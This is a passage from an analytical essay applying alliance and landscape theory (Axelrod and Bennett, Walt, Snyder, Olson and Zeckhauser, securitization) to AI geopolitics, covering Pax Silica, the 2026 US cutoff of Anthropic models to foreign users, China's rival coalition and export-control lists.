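Each pair of actors, *i* and *j*, has a propensity, *p*<sub>ij</sub>, which is positive if they have reasons to work together and negative if they have reasons to oppose each other. It must be the same in both directions. Each actor also has a size, *s*, because a large friend or enemy matters more than a small one. A configuration, X, puts every actor in one of two camps. The distance between two actors, *d*<sub>ij</sub>(X), is 0 if they are in the same camp and 1 if not.

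An actor's frustration is the sum, over all the others, of size times propensity times distance:

F<sub>i</sub>(X) = Σ<sub>j</sub> *s*<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>ij</sub> *d*<sub>ij</sub>(X)

Frustration is high when an actor is cut off from large friends and low when it is on the opposite side from large enemies. The energy of the configuration combines everyone's frustration, weighted by size. Counting each pair once, it is:

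E(X) = Σ<sub>i<j</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>ij</sub> *d*<sub>ij</sub>(X)

(Axelrod and Bennett count each pair twice, which doubles every energy but leaves their order unchanged.)

When an actor reduces its frustration by changing camps, only its own distances to other actors change. Since propensities are also the same in both directions, the energy of the whole system falls by the reduction in frustration times the actor's size. Every self-interested move therefore lowers the energy, so the system can never return to an earlier configuration. The number of configurations is finite, so the moves must eventually stop.

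The actors stop moving at a local minimum, which is a Nash equilibrium because no actor can gain by moving alone. The theory's name comes from picturing the configurations as a landscape in which the system rolls downhill into a valley. If there are several valleys, the starting point can determine which one the system reaches, and that valley may not be the deepest.

### An invented example

In an imaginary example with four actors, A and B are powers of size 3, and C and D are smaller actors of size 1. A and B are hostile, with a propensity of −2, while A and C are close, with a propensity of +2. Every other pair (AD, BC, BD and CD) has a propensity of +1.

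Because A and B are so hostile, every configuration that puts them together has an energy of 0 or more. These are the other four:

| Camps | Energy | Energy if AD falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, D against B | **−12** | −12 |
| A, C against B, D | −11 | **−14** |
| A, D against B, C | −8 | −8 |
| A against B, C, D | −9 | −12 |

In the first row, the split between A and B contributes 3 × 3 × (−2), or −18. Separating B from C and from D adds 3 for each pair, which brings the total to −12. No other grouping gives a lower total, so both small actors join A.

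D's choice is close, however. A and B attract it equally, and it joins A only because C is in A's camp. If the propensity between A and D fell from 1 to below 2/3, perhaps after a trade dispute, the minimum would move to the second row and D would join B. A researcher who estimated this propensity at 0.7 would therefore put D in A's camp, while one who estimated it at 0.6 would put D in B's. C's place is much more secure, because C would leave only if its propensity with A fell from 2 to below 2/3. Measurement errors are thus most likely to change the model's predictions for actors like D, whose choices are close.

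A change in size can also make an actor switch sides, even if propensities stay the same. With the original numbers, D would join B if B's size rose above 4, and C would follow if B's size rose above 5.

The example is unbalanced in Heider's sense because C is friendly with both A and B. No arrangement can satisfy C completely, but the model still produces a stable one.

### Seventeen countries and nine companies

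Axelrod and Bennett first tried to predict the sides of the Second World War. They took Europe's five major powers (Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union) and the twelve countries that had a defence or neutrality pact with at least one of them, leaving out Belgium and Albania. They used the pacts to choose the countries, but not to predict the sides. They measured each country's size with an index of national capabilities.

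Axelrod and Bennett built each of the 136 propensities from five factors with equal weight. An ethnic conflict, a border disagreement and a recent war each counted as −1. Similar religions raised the propensity and different ones lowered it. Sharing a type of government, whether democratic, fascist or communist, counted as +1, and having different types counted as −1. They wanted to include economic ties but lacked the data.

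Seventeen countries can divide into two camps in 65,536 ways. With data from 1936, the model had only two local minima. One matched the actual wartime division except for Poland and Portugal. The other set the Soviet Union, Greece and Yugoslavia against most of the rest. The chance that at least one of two random guesses would do as well as the better prediction is about 0.5 percent.

The model put Poland on Germany's side because Poland had even more reason to oppose the Soviet Union. (A footnote in the paper calls this the anti-German side, evidently by mistake.) When the model used data from 1939, it put Poland on the correct side. Propensities had barely changed, except where Romania's becoming authoritarian in 1938 affected them, but Germany had mobilised faster than the Soviet Union, so it had become the larger enemy. The only remaining error was Portugal, which stayed neutral in the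 war and was placed with Germany because it was Catholic. A random guess would do that well about three times in 10,000.

The second test concerned the computer industry. In 1988 two alliances were promoting rival standards for Unix, an operating system that existed in several incompatible versions. AT&T and Sun led one, and the other included IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard. Axelrod and Bennett reported the test in 1993, and Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues gave a full account in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995).

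A company wants many backers for its standard but would rather not help its rivals. The researchers assumed that these two motives cancel out for distant rivals, giving a propensity of 0, and that the reluctance to help is stronger for close rivals, giving −1. They counted two companies as close rivals if both specialised in technical workstations or both sold a broad range of computers.

These propensities split each kind of company in two, but they do not determine which half of the specialists will join which half of the generalists. Given that AT&T and Sun are partners, the model places six of the other seven companies correctly and gets IBM wrong. Random guessing would do at least as well one time in sixteen.

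### What the two cases can show

The tests are direct evidence that one model can describe how both states and technology companies take sides. In both cases, a simple rule about pairs of actors placed most of them on the correct side without accounting for diplomacy or corporate strategy. This weakens the claim that ideas from international relations cannot apply to companies at all.

The two cases share a formula, but similar governments attract each other in the European test, while similar companies repel each other in the Unix test. The formula takes these propensities as inputs, and the researchers needed a different theory in each case to supply them. Someone applying the model to AI would have to decide whether two similar actors are natural partners or natural rivals, because the formula doesn't determine this.

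The European result is also less impressive than its odds suggest. Axelrod and Bennett already knew which side each country had taken when they chose their five factors, although weighting the factors equally left them less room to adjust the result. They also counted Poland as an opponent of Germany because Germany invaded it. Axis attacks also brought Denmark, Greece, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union into the war, so for these countries the test measures whom the Axis attacked as much as which side each country preferred. In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany, and the two countries then divided Poland. If the test had used the alignments of that autumn, its prediction for the Soviet Union would have been wrong.

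Both tests also assumed at most two camps. *Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization* extends the model to neutral countries, so Portugal could be classed as neutral.

The French physicist Serge Galam raised a more basic objection in *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"* (1998). In physics, a system is frustrated when no arrangement can satisfy all its parts at once. Galam argues that the model as fitted contains no such frustration, so most of the conclusions Axelrod and Bennett drew from it do not follow. *Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization* replies that the dispute is mainly about words, since Axelrod and Bennett used "frustration" to mean each actor's contribution to the energy.

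A more substantive reply is that Poland, Germany and the Soviet Union were all hostile to one another, and two camps cannot keep three enemies apart. Physicists call this frustration. It helps explain how the 1936 data could produce two quite different stable divisions of Europe, which a system without frustration would not have.

*Optimizing Conflicts in the Formation of Strategic Alliances* describes Galam's own model, in which a camp as a whole can put military or economic pressure on an actor to join. This addition is useful because landscape theory takes propensities as fixed, but a government that controls the supply of chips can try to change them.

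### A later test on the Cold War

A harder test came from Africa, where newly independent countries had to position themselves between the American and Soviet blocs. *Did the Cold War Produce Development Clusters in Africa?* (Castaneda Dower, Gokmen and colleagues, 2021) used landscape theory to predict how the continent would divide. The model left out the superpowers. The propensity between two African countries depended only on how close they were in geography, language, religion and genetic ancestry, and on whether they shared a border or a former coloniser.

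The continent's countries could be divided in about 140 trillion ways, and more than 80 of these divisions were Nash equilibria. That was too many for a useful prediction, so the researchers looked for a division that no group of countries would want to leave, even if its members could move together. Only one division met this condition, and it split the continent roughly into north and south.

Castaneda Dower and colleagues checked the model's predicted blocs against votes in the United Nations General Assembly. They chose these votes because there are many of them and they are highly political but not binding, so a country can show its sympathies with little consequence. From 1960 to 1991, countries in one predicted bloc were more likely to vote with the United States, and those in the other with the Soviet Union. The pattern disappeared after the Cold War, which suggests that the blocs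 reflected something specific to the superpowers' rivalry and not just a lasting difference between regions.

This is better evidence than the European case in one respect, because the researchers compared the prediction with thousands of choices that governments made for themselves. But the result is fairly weak. The predicted division did better than "over 90%" of random ones, so as many as one random division in ten may have done just as well. The researchers also used the votes to decide which bloc to call Western. Their division is uncorrelated with one that other scholars based on which superpower sold each country its arms. A country might well vote with Moscow but buy weapons from Washington, and its "side" would then depend on which measure one used.

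### Where propensities in AI would come from

AI raises the same difficulty because countries and companies have several kinds of relevant ties. Security ties are the most obvious. A country that relies on American troops for its defence has a strong reason to side with the United States. Its chip supply may give it another, and Washington has built Pax Silica on this tie. Regulation could bring together countries that want similar rules for developers. Markets could pull a country towards whichever power buys its exports or sells it the cheapest models.

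These ties do not always place a state in the same group. The Netherlands is a member of NATO, and the American-led supply chain depends on a Dutch company, ASML. But the country regulates AI as part of the European Union, whose rules American companies have often opposed, and ASML has a commercial interest in selling to China. Giving security the most weight would put the Netherlands firmly with the United States, while giving regulation the most weight would put it in an independent European group. Weighting all the ties equally, as in the European test, would only hide this conflict.

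Choosing a measure of size is just as hard. By Segal's figures, the United States has about five times China's computing performance but fewer than three times as many notable models. Its pull relative to China's would therefore be almost twice as strong if size were measured by compute rather than by notable models.

Landscape theory also assumes that propensities are mutual, but in AI they often aren't. A lagging developer may want access to a leader's models, while the leader wants to deny it. If the lagging developer always gains by joining the leader's camp and the leader always gains by leaving, neither ever settles, and the proof that the system stabilizes no longer holds.

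National AI strategies offer some direct evidence on one kind of tie between governments, shared policies. J. P. Singh's team at George Mason University analysed the strategies of more than 70 countries with topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often appear together. Singh (2026) reports in Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance* that the EU countries cluster around an approach that balances competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, while Latin American countries cluster around building on their existing digital infrastructure. China and the United States don't cluster with any other country, and each has its own strategy, concerned mainly with global dominance, research and scientific expertise.

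These clusters don't match the geopolitical camps. The United States is not grouped with its European allies, and Spain belongs to both the European and the Latin American clusters. Sweden shares one topic with the EU and a second with Finland. The second combines social and labour policy with support for start-ups. The World Bank's approach is similar to those of many developing countries. Singh takes these links as a sign that "something like global cooperation is already taking place", at least outside the two leading powers.

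That claim goes further than the evidence. Topic modelling measures what governments write about, and two governments can write about the same things because they learned from each other, hired similar consultants or are rivals. The American and Chinese strategies both give a central place to global dominance, which is hardly a reason for the two countries to trust each other. Similarity can also cause conflict, as it did among the Unix companies.

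Shared commitments may also reveal little about who will side with whom when nearly everyone makes them. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found that 71 of 74 national strategies support AI research and 68 support the ethical use of AI.

Still, the overlapping clusters are a problem for any theory that sorts countries into two camps. Spain can share its European partners' approach to ethics and also learn from Latin America about digital infrastructure, because neither requires it to break with anyone. A country has to choose between groups only when one withholds its benefits from members of the other, as a supplier of advanced chips can.

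## Alliances between states over AI

Landscape theory predicts which countries will align, but not what they will do for one another. Japan and Kazakhstan have both joined the American-led Pax Silica, yet only Japan has a treaty that commits the United States to its defence.

An alliance is a promise between states to support each other against an outside threat. In Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Each member decides how much to help, by taking "such action as it deems necessary", but NATO is still an alliance because an attack obliges its members to do something.

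Politicians and journalists use the word for looser arrangements too:

| Arrangement | What members promise | What they owe a member under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Support against an outside threat | Help, in a form each may choose |
| Supply agreement | To sell, buy or invest on agreed terms | Nothing beyond the terms |
| Standards club | To follow common rules | Nothing |
| Shared research project | Money, staff or equipment | Nothing |

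The threat that an alliance guards against can be economic. In 2022 Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, and Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, proposed an "economic Article 5", under which democracies would help one another if an authoritarian state tried to coerce any of them through trade. A supply agreement with such a clause would be an alliance in the full sense.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

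Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) covers the whole supply chain from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and frontier models.

The text commits its signatories to little. They "encourage" joint efforts, "seek" trusted networks and "intend" to strengthen cooperation on economic and national security. Their strongest commitment is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, which a government can meet by trying, even if it fails. They don't define a trusted partner.

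Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), calls the Pax Silica declaration "non-binding". According to Agence Europe, Washington reassured hesitant European governments that the declaration had no legal force and brought no financial obligations. If China stopped selling Japan gallium, a metal used in some chips, Japan could not accuse South Korea of breaking the declaration by doing nothing, because South Korea never promised to act.

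Pax Silica's membership grew quickly, since joining requires so little. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) became the eighth and ninth signatories (Hudson Institute, 2026). By late June there were 24, including the European Union, and by August there were 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*. Another 2026 document, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories by then. It covers access to AI, AI development and digital infrastructure, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This shared commitment makes it the beginnings of a standards club.

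In November 2026, a smaller group of ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes it as an agreement to coordinate the protection of AI technology and infrastructure. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE.

The signatories proposed five working groups, on subjects from innovation policy to technology security. They imposed no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

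The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate project to verify cargo, starting in Panama, could receive up to $50 million.

At the end of 2026, Pax Silica is a political statement with some supply projects attached. It contains no mutual obligation of the kind that makes an alliance. Several members are allied with the United States, but through older treaties about armed attack.

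### Which threat states balance against

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) is the standard account of why states ally. Walt argued that states balance, or ally against, whichever state seems most threatening, not whichever is most powerful, as earlier realists expected. Threat depends on total power, proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. This explains why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States in the Cold War even though it was the stronger superpower. The Soviet Union was closer, had large armies suited to invasion, and seemed more aggressive. Walt found that states in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 balanced far more often than they bandwagoned, or allied with the source of the threat.

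Three of these factors apply to AI fairly directly. Power includes compute, money and talent. Offensive capability includes models that can break into networks, and governments judge intentions in AI much as they do elsewhere. Proximity applies poorly, because distance doesn't weaken a cyber attack. The closest substitute is exposure, which is how much a country relies on systems that a foreign government can reach or switch off.

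Most of the countries with advanced chip industries have sided with the United States, but if states balanced against AI power alone, they would combine against it. Yurieva reports in *Who moves next in the global AI race?* that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, and that the second figure probably understates China's total because it leaves out government funds. Walt's theory can explain the choice of Japan and South Korea, which are close to China and worry about its intentions. But they worried about Chinese ships and missiles long before Chinese AI models, so their choice is weak evidence of whether AI itself causes states to balance.

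Other members are harder to explain as balancers. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama among the countries that joined in June. China is Chile's largest export market, and Kazakhstan shares a long border with China. Smugglers have used the UAE to get advanced chips into China, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, though the UAE has since moved away from Chinese technology in return for a place in the coalition.

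The political scientist Randall Schweller has a better explanation for such cases. He argued in 1994 that states often join the stronger side for profit, without feeling threatened by anyone. A mineral exporter can sign a non-binding declaration, hope for American investment, and go on selling to China.

### Abandonment and entrapment

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Glenn Snyder described two fears that allied states have about each other. One is abandonment, in which an ally fails to help when needed, and the other is entrapment, in which an ally drags a state into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A state that commits itself firmly gives its ally less reason to desert it, but the ally may then take more risks and expect support. During the Cold War, Europeans worried both that the United States wouldn't risk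 its own cities to defend Europe and that it would start a war that destroyed European cities.

The EU's terms for joining Pax Silica show the same trade-off. The EU insisted that membership would not affect its export controls, its screening of foreign investment or its freedom to regulate, as Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports. Those conditions protect it from entrapment in an American campaign against China. Although the EU declined to make a firm commitment itself, the Commission wanted the United States to confirm that Europe would have access to advanced chips without export restrictions, which would protect it from abandonment.

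On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and that the company could not easily apply a nationality rule on a shared cloud service. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. US allies Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan received no exemption, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

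Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "It is never a good idea to have one option," as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Within days, G7 leaders were discussing a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) report in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*. The US lifted its export controls at the end of the month, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes.

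This was an unusual kind of abandonment, because a country that uses a foreign model every day can lose it at any time, whereas a military ally finds out whether its patron will come to its aid only if there is a war. The cause may also have nothing to do with the ally. Fortune (2026) suggests that the order may have had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic than with foreign use, and calls foreign customers "collateral damage".

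That weakens one of the remedies in Snyder's theory, which is for a state that fears abandonment to show more loyalty. Loyalty helps only if the leader punishes disloyalty, so it gives no protection against a domestic dispute in Washington. The other remedy is to depend less on the leader, and many governments chose it. Euronews (2026) reported that European politicians called for more investment in home-grown technology, and Brookings argued that the cutoff had fed ambitions for "AI sovereignty" in many parts of the world. Those ambitions predated the cutoff, since the EU had launched its own technology sovereignty plan earlier that month. The EU still signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on 25 June, less than two weeks after the cutoff.

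Entrapment also has an AI counterpart. Under American pressure, ASML stopped selling its advanced machines to China, and South Korean firms restricted their memory sales and the upgrading of their Chinese plants. Both gave up revenue for a policy that Washington designed. Members of an anti-Chinese coalition are also obvious targets for Chinese retaliation. The Elcano Royal Institute notes that China used its dominance in minerals to exert pressure when it introduced controls on gallium and germanium in 2023.

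Joining an alliance over AI can also provoke opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### Who pays, and what allies can pool

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) why large allies tend to pay more than their share. If an alliance deters an attack, it protects every member, including those that contributed little.

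Suppose a country values total defence spending, G, at *a* ln G, where *a* measures how much it has at stake. An extra unit of spending is worth *a*/G to it and costs 1. Country A, with *a* = 6, will spend until G reaches 6. Country B, with *a* = 3, would spend 3 alone, but once A has spent 6, another unit is worth only 0.5 to B, so B spends nothing. That unit would be worth 1.5 to the two countries together, and both would be better off if total spending rose to 9 and they shared the cost suitably. The alliance therefore spends too little, and the larger member pays for all of it. Real allies rarely contribute nothing, but Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964 NATO's larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

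The result requires that nobody can exclude a member from the benefits. Published safety research and repairs to widely used open-source software meet that condition. Access to chips and models doesn't, because the supplier can refuse it. A leader that controls access can make its partners contribute. The United States lacked that power when it deterred the Soviet Union on behalf of all NATO members at once.

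Mineral supplies fall somewhere in between. China refines almost 90 percent of the world's rare earths. Every member would be safer if refineries existed elsewhere, but each manufacturer would rather buy from China while others pay to keep those refineries in business. The declaration does not provide for coordinated purchasing, price floors or strategic reserves, and The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* argues that private investors will stay cautious without such measures.

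Britain is a partial exception to the rule that small allies free-ride. Its AI Security Institute tests American models before release, and the results can benefit everyone who uses them. Britain also gains early knowledge of what the models can do. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), in September 2026 the White House wanted an American review to come first. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that by October the White House had dropped its request that developers withhold unreleased models from the institute. But Washington can still decide whether the work continues.

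Alliance theory fits AI less well where it assumes that allies add their strength together. Two armies are usually stronger than one, but ten countries with models a year behind the frontier still lack a frontier model. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished goods that depend on the sum of contributions from those that depend on the largest contribution ("best shot") or the smallest ("weakest link"). A frontier model is close to a best-shot good. If the leader shares it, an ally gains little by building a weaker one, except as insurance against losing access. Keeping chips from a rival is closer to a weakest-link good, since one careless member can undo the efforts of the rest.

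Chip production is different again, because its stages depend on one another. American design can't replace TSMC's factories or the machines made by the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands therefore has far more influence over AI than its size would give it in a military alliance. Allies can also pool some things in the ordinary way, including compute, money and warnings about cyber attacks, but they can't easily make up for the loss of the leader by combining.

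### China's coalition

China has organised its own coalition around AI governance, though it is closer to a standards club than to an alliance. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and China announced it in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with 29 founding members. Yurieva describes it as an intergovernmental body for governance, international cooperation and institutional coordination.

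Some scholars would call this soft balancing, Robert Pape's term for using institutions and diplomacy to frustrate a stronger state without confronting it militarily. The term fits Beijing better than it fits some other members. A developing country may join to gain a say in rules that richer countries would otherwise write, and Yurieva allows that some countries may join both coalitions. The membership counts of 29 and 25 are therefore a poor guide to who would support whom in a crisis.

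China's open-weight models may matter more than its organisation. A foreign government cannot revoke model weights that a state has already downloaded, so relying on these models carries a lower risk of abandonment than relying on access through an American company's servers. But the state still needs chips to run the model, and it has no guarantee of receiving the next version, especially if Beijing adopts the limits on foreign access it has been considering.

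Chinese official media present Pax Silica as a threat to cooperation. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it an "exclusive small circle" and warns that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation. A government that felt threatened would likely react this way, but so would one that simply wanted to divide its rivals.

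### Should democracies lead first and bargain later?

Amodei made the best-known case for a coalition of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his "entente strategy", democracies would secure their supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer its benefits to a widening group of countries in return for support. Eventually, their remaining adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

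The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that the entente would be racing to build something nobody knows how to control, so neither side would win. He proposed instead that the United States and China each stop their own companies from building uncontrollable systems, which they would do out of self-interest, without first trusting each other. The two men disagree mainly about whether developers can make powerful AI safe while staying ahead.

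Even if they can, an excluded state may not trust the bargain offered at the end. Suppose it values catching up at 1, has a chance *q* of doing so, and would lose *c* by continuing to race. The coalition offers it benefits worth *s*, and it believes there is a chance *r* that the coalition will keep its word. It should accept only if *rs* is greater than *q* − *c*. With *q* at 0.4, *c* at 0.1 and *s* at 0.5, *r* must be above 0.6. If a longer lead cuts *q* to 0.2, *r* need only be above 0.2, which supports Amodei's point that a longer lead makes the offer easier to accept. But a longer lead also makes it easier for the coalition to break its promise, so *r* may fall as well.

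The June cutoff lowers *r*, because a government that withdrew models from its own allies without warning will find it harder to persuade China that it would keep supplying a former rival. Katzke and Futerman's objection also applies. They argue that a public plan for military superiority gives excluded states a reason to race harder or to obstruct the leader before it succeeds.

A coalition could limit these problems by making access depend on published rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only states with certified regulation of frontier AI be allowed to import advanced chips. The United States, its allies and companies would also form a very large joint project to train frontier models at heavily secured sites. The project would start with a pilot, grow gradually, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements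 with adversaries. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate, safer and less adversarial than projects run by large technology companies or single states.

Belfield's main source of leverage, the concentration of the AI supply chain, is real. He notes that many steps in the chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59. His argument from cost looks weaker. He expected frontier training to require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could afford, but private investors put nearly $286 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. Companies that can raise such sums need a public partner less. China would also not see a project that excluded it and controlled its supply of chips as peaceful, whatever the members intended.

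Pax Silica differs from the entente of democracies that Amodei described because it includes Qatar and the UAE, monarchies that contribute capital and energy. Amodei has more recently proposed that democracies should defend one another, which would require a mutual obligation that Pax Silica lacks.

### Countries that gain by not choosing

Middle powers cannot set the terms of the competition, but they have something that both leading states want. Those that have not committed to either side are swing states, and each leading state may offer them benefits to win them over or keep them from joining the other side.

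Egypt showed the rewards and dangers of dealing with both Cold War blocs in the 1950s. It sought American money for the Aswan High Dam while buying arms from the Soviet bloc. The United States withdrew its offer in 1956, and Egypt got its dam only because the Soviet Union later agreed to help pay for it.

Asia Times noted that India was excluded from the first Pax Silica summit, and the Elcano Royal Institute attributed this to India's lack of frontier capabilities in any critical stage of the chip supply chain. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reports that by November 2026 India was one of the ten signatories in San Francisco. Because the declaration is loose, India could sign it without giving up its other partnerships, including its membership of BRICS, which includes China. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads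 Pax Silica, presents this looseness as an advantage, telling IANS in *AI security* (2026) that the grouping "remains very flexible".

The EU is trying something similar from inside the coalition. It joined Pax Silica while trying to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. France had compared Pax Silica to colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Independence will be expensive. Yurieva reports that European private equity and venture capital firms put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025 and $6.21 billion into American ones.

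How long a country can avoid choosing between the United States and China depends on what it needs. A ministry can run a Chinese open-weight model alongside an American one, and neither supplier can easily stop it. Advanced chips are scarcer, and the Elcano Royal Institute expects Washington to tolerate neutrality only while it poses no risk to critical supply chains. It predicts that in a shortage, the United States will supply allies before countries that are only clients. A country that plans to stay neutral therefore has reason to buy its chips before a shortage begins.

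## How rivals come to be named as enemies

Members of an alliance have to agree on what they are defending against, and governments often do this by publicly or legally naming an actor as a threat. This is called enemy designation, and it changes what others may do to that actor.

Designation differs from threat perception, which is only a belief. A government may fear a country for years without saying so, or denounce one it doesn't much fear to please voters. Designation also differs from commercial rivalry. Airbus and Boeing have fought over customers for decades while their governments remained allies, and Moonshot and OpenAI would compete in much the same way if the United States and China were close allies. But once the American government puts a company on certain lists, a supplier may break the law by selling it a chip that was legal to sell the day before, even if the company has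 done nothing in between.

### What makes an enemy

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, argued in *The Concept of the Political* that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. He meant a public enemy, faced by a whole people, rather than someone whom individuals hate. Such an enemy need not be evil or an economic competitor, and trading with it may be profitable. It is an enemy because a fight to the death with it is possible, and Schmitt thought only the state could decide when that was the case. His account explains how a country can do business with its enemy, but it gives no way to tell whether the state has chosen the wrong enemy.

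Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, added a role between friend and enemy in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). Enemies deny each other's right to exist as independent states, so they recognise no limit on violence between them. Rivals accept that right but may still fight over disputes. Friends settle their disputes without violence and help each other against outsiders. States learn these roles from how others treat them. A state that others treat as an enemy has to prepare for the worst, and the others can then take its preparations as evidence that it is hostile.

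By Wendt's test, the United States and China are rivals. Donald Trump said that "we're having a very good relationship with China right now" on the day in November 2026 when his administration announced new limits on Chinese access to American chips. Some people in the AI industry talk as if the two countries were enemies. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer recounts.

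Securitization theory, set out by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), describes how such talk takes effect. A speaker declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The issue becomes a security matter only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) applies the theory to an article by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which "we" seems to mean both Altman and the United States. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews academic and policy writing and concludes that securitization largely drives the comparison with the Cold War.

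An attempt at securitization can fail. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a congressional commission on China made an American project of that kind its top recommendation, on evidence that Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* calls "threadbare". The theory draws attention to the difference between these two audiences but doesn't explain it well. The theory also risks being circular if the only evidence that an audience has accepted a threat is the policy that the acceptance is supposed to explain.

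Realists object that capabilities make enemies, not words. A government can't be sure of another's intentions, so it has to plan for what the other could do. The United States and communist China denounced each other for two decades and then, in the early 1970s, drew together against the Soviet Union. Neither had changed its form of government, and the friendlier language came after the common interest. In AI policy, Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes how American concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general narrowed during 2021 and 2022 to concern about China. A realist can explain this change in the same way, since no other foreign state was as close to the frontier.

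This objection explains why China became the main suspect better than it explains Washington's response. Capabilities don't determine whether a government responds with a speech, a licence requirement or a ban, or which companies it targets.

### Lists of companies and lists of countries

In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. It has revised those controls repeatedly, and both governments now use several legal instruments to name foreign companies:

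| Instrument | Who decides | Whom it names | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of American departments | Foreign companies, institutes and individuals | Suppliers need a licence to send them American technology |
| List of Chinese military companies | The Pentagon | Companies it links to China's armed forces | The Pentagon may not sign contracts with them |
| Remote-access rule | The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and the Commerce Department issued it | Companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo | Suppliers need a licence to send chips to data centres that serve them on a large scale |
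| Chinese export control list | China's commerce ministry | Foreign companies | Exporters may not send them goods with military uses |

Of the American instruments, the Entity List depends most on conduct. The committee that maintains it must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy, or is likely to. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one, so a mistaken listing is hard to undo. In 2025 it listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted discussions of AI safety with foreign scientists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that the listing had complicated cooperation between the two countries.

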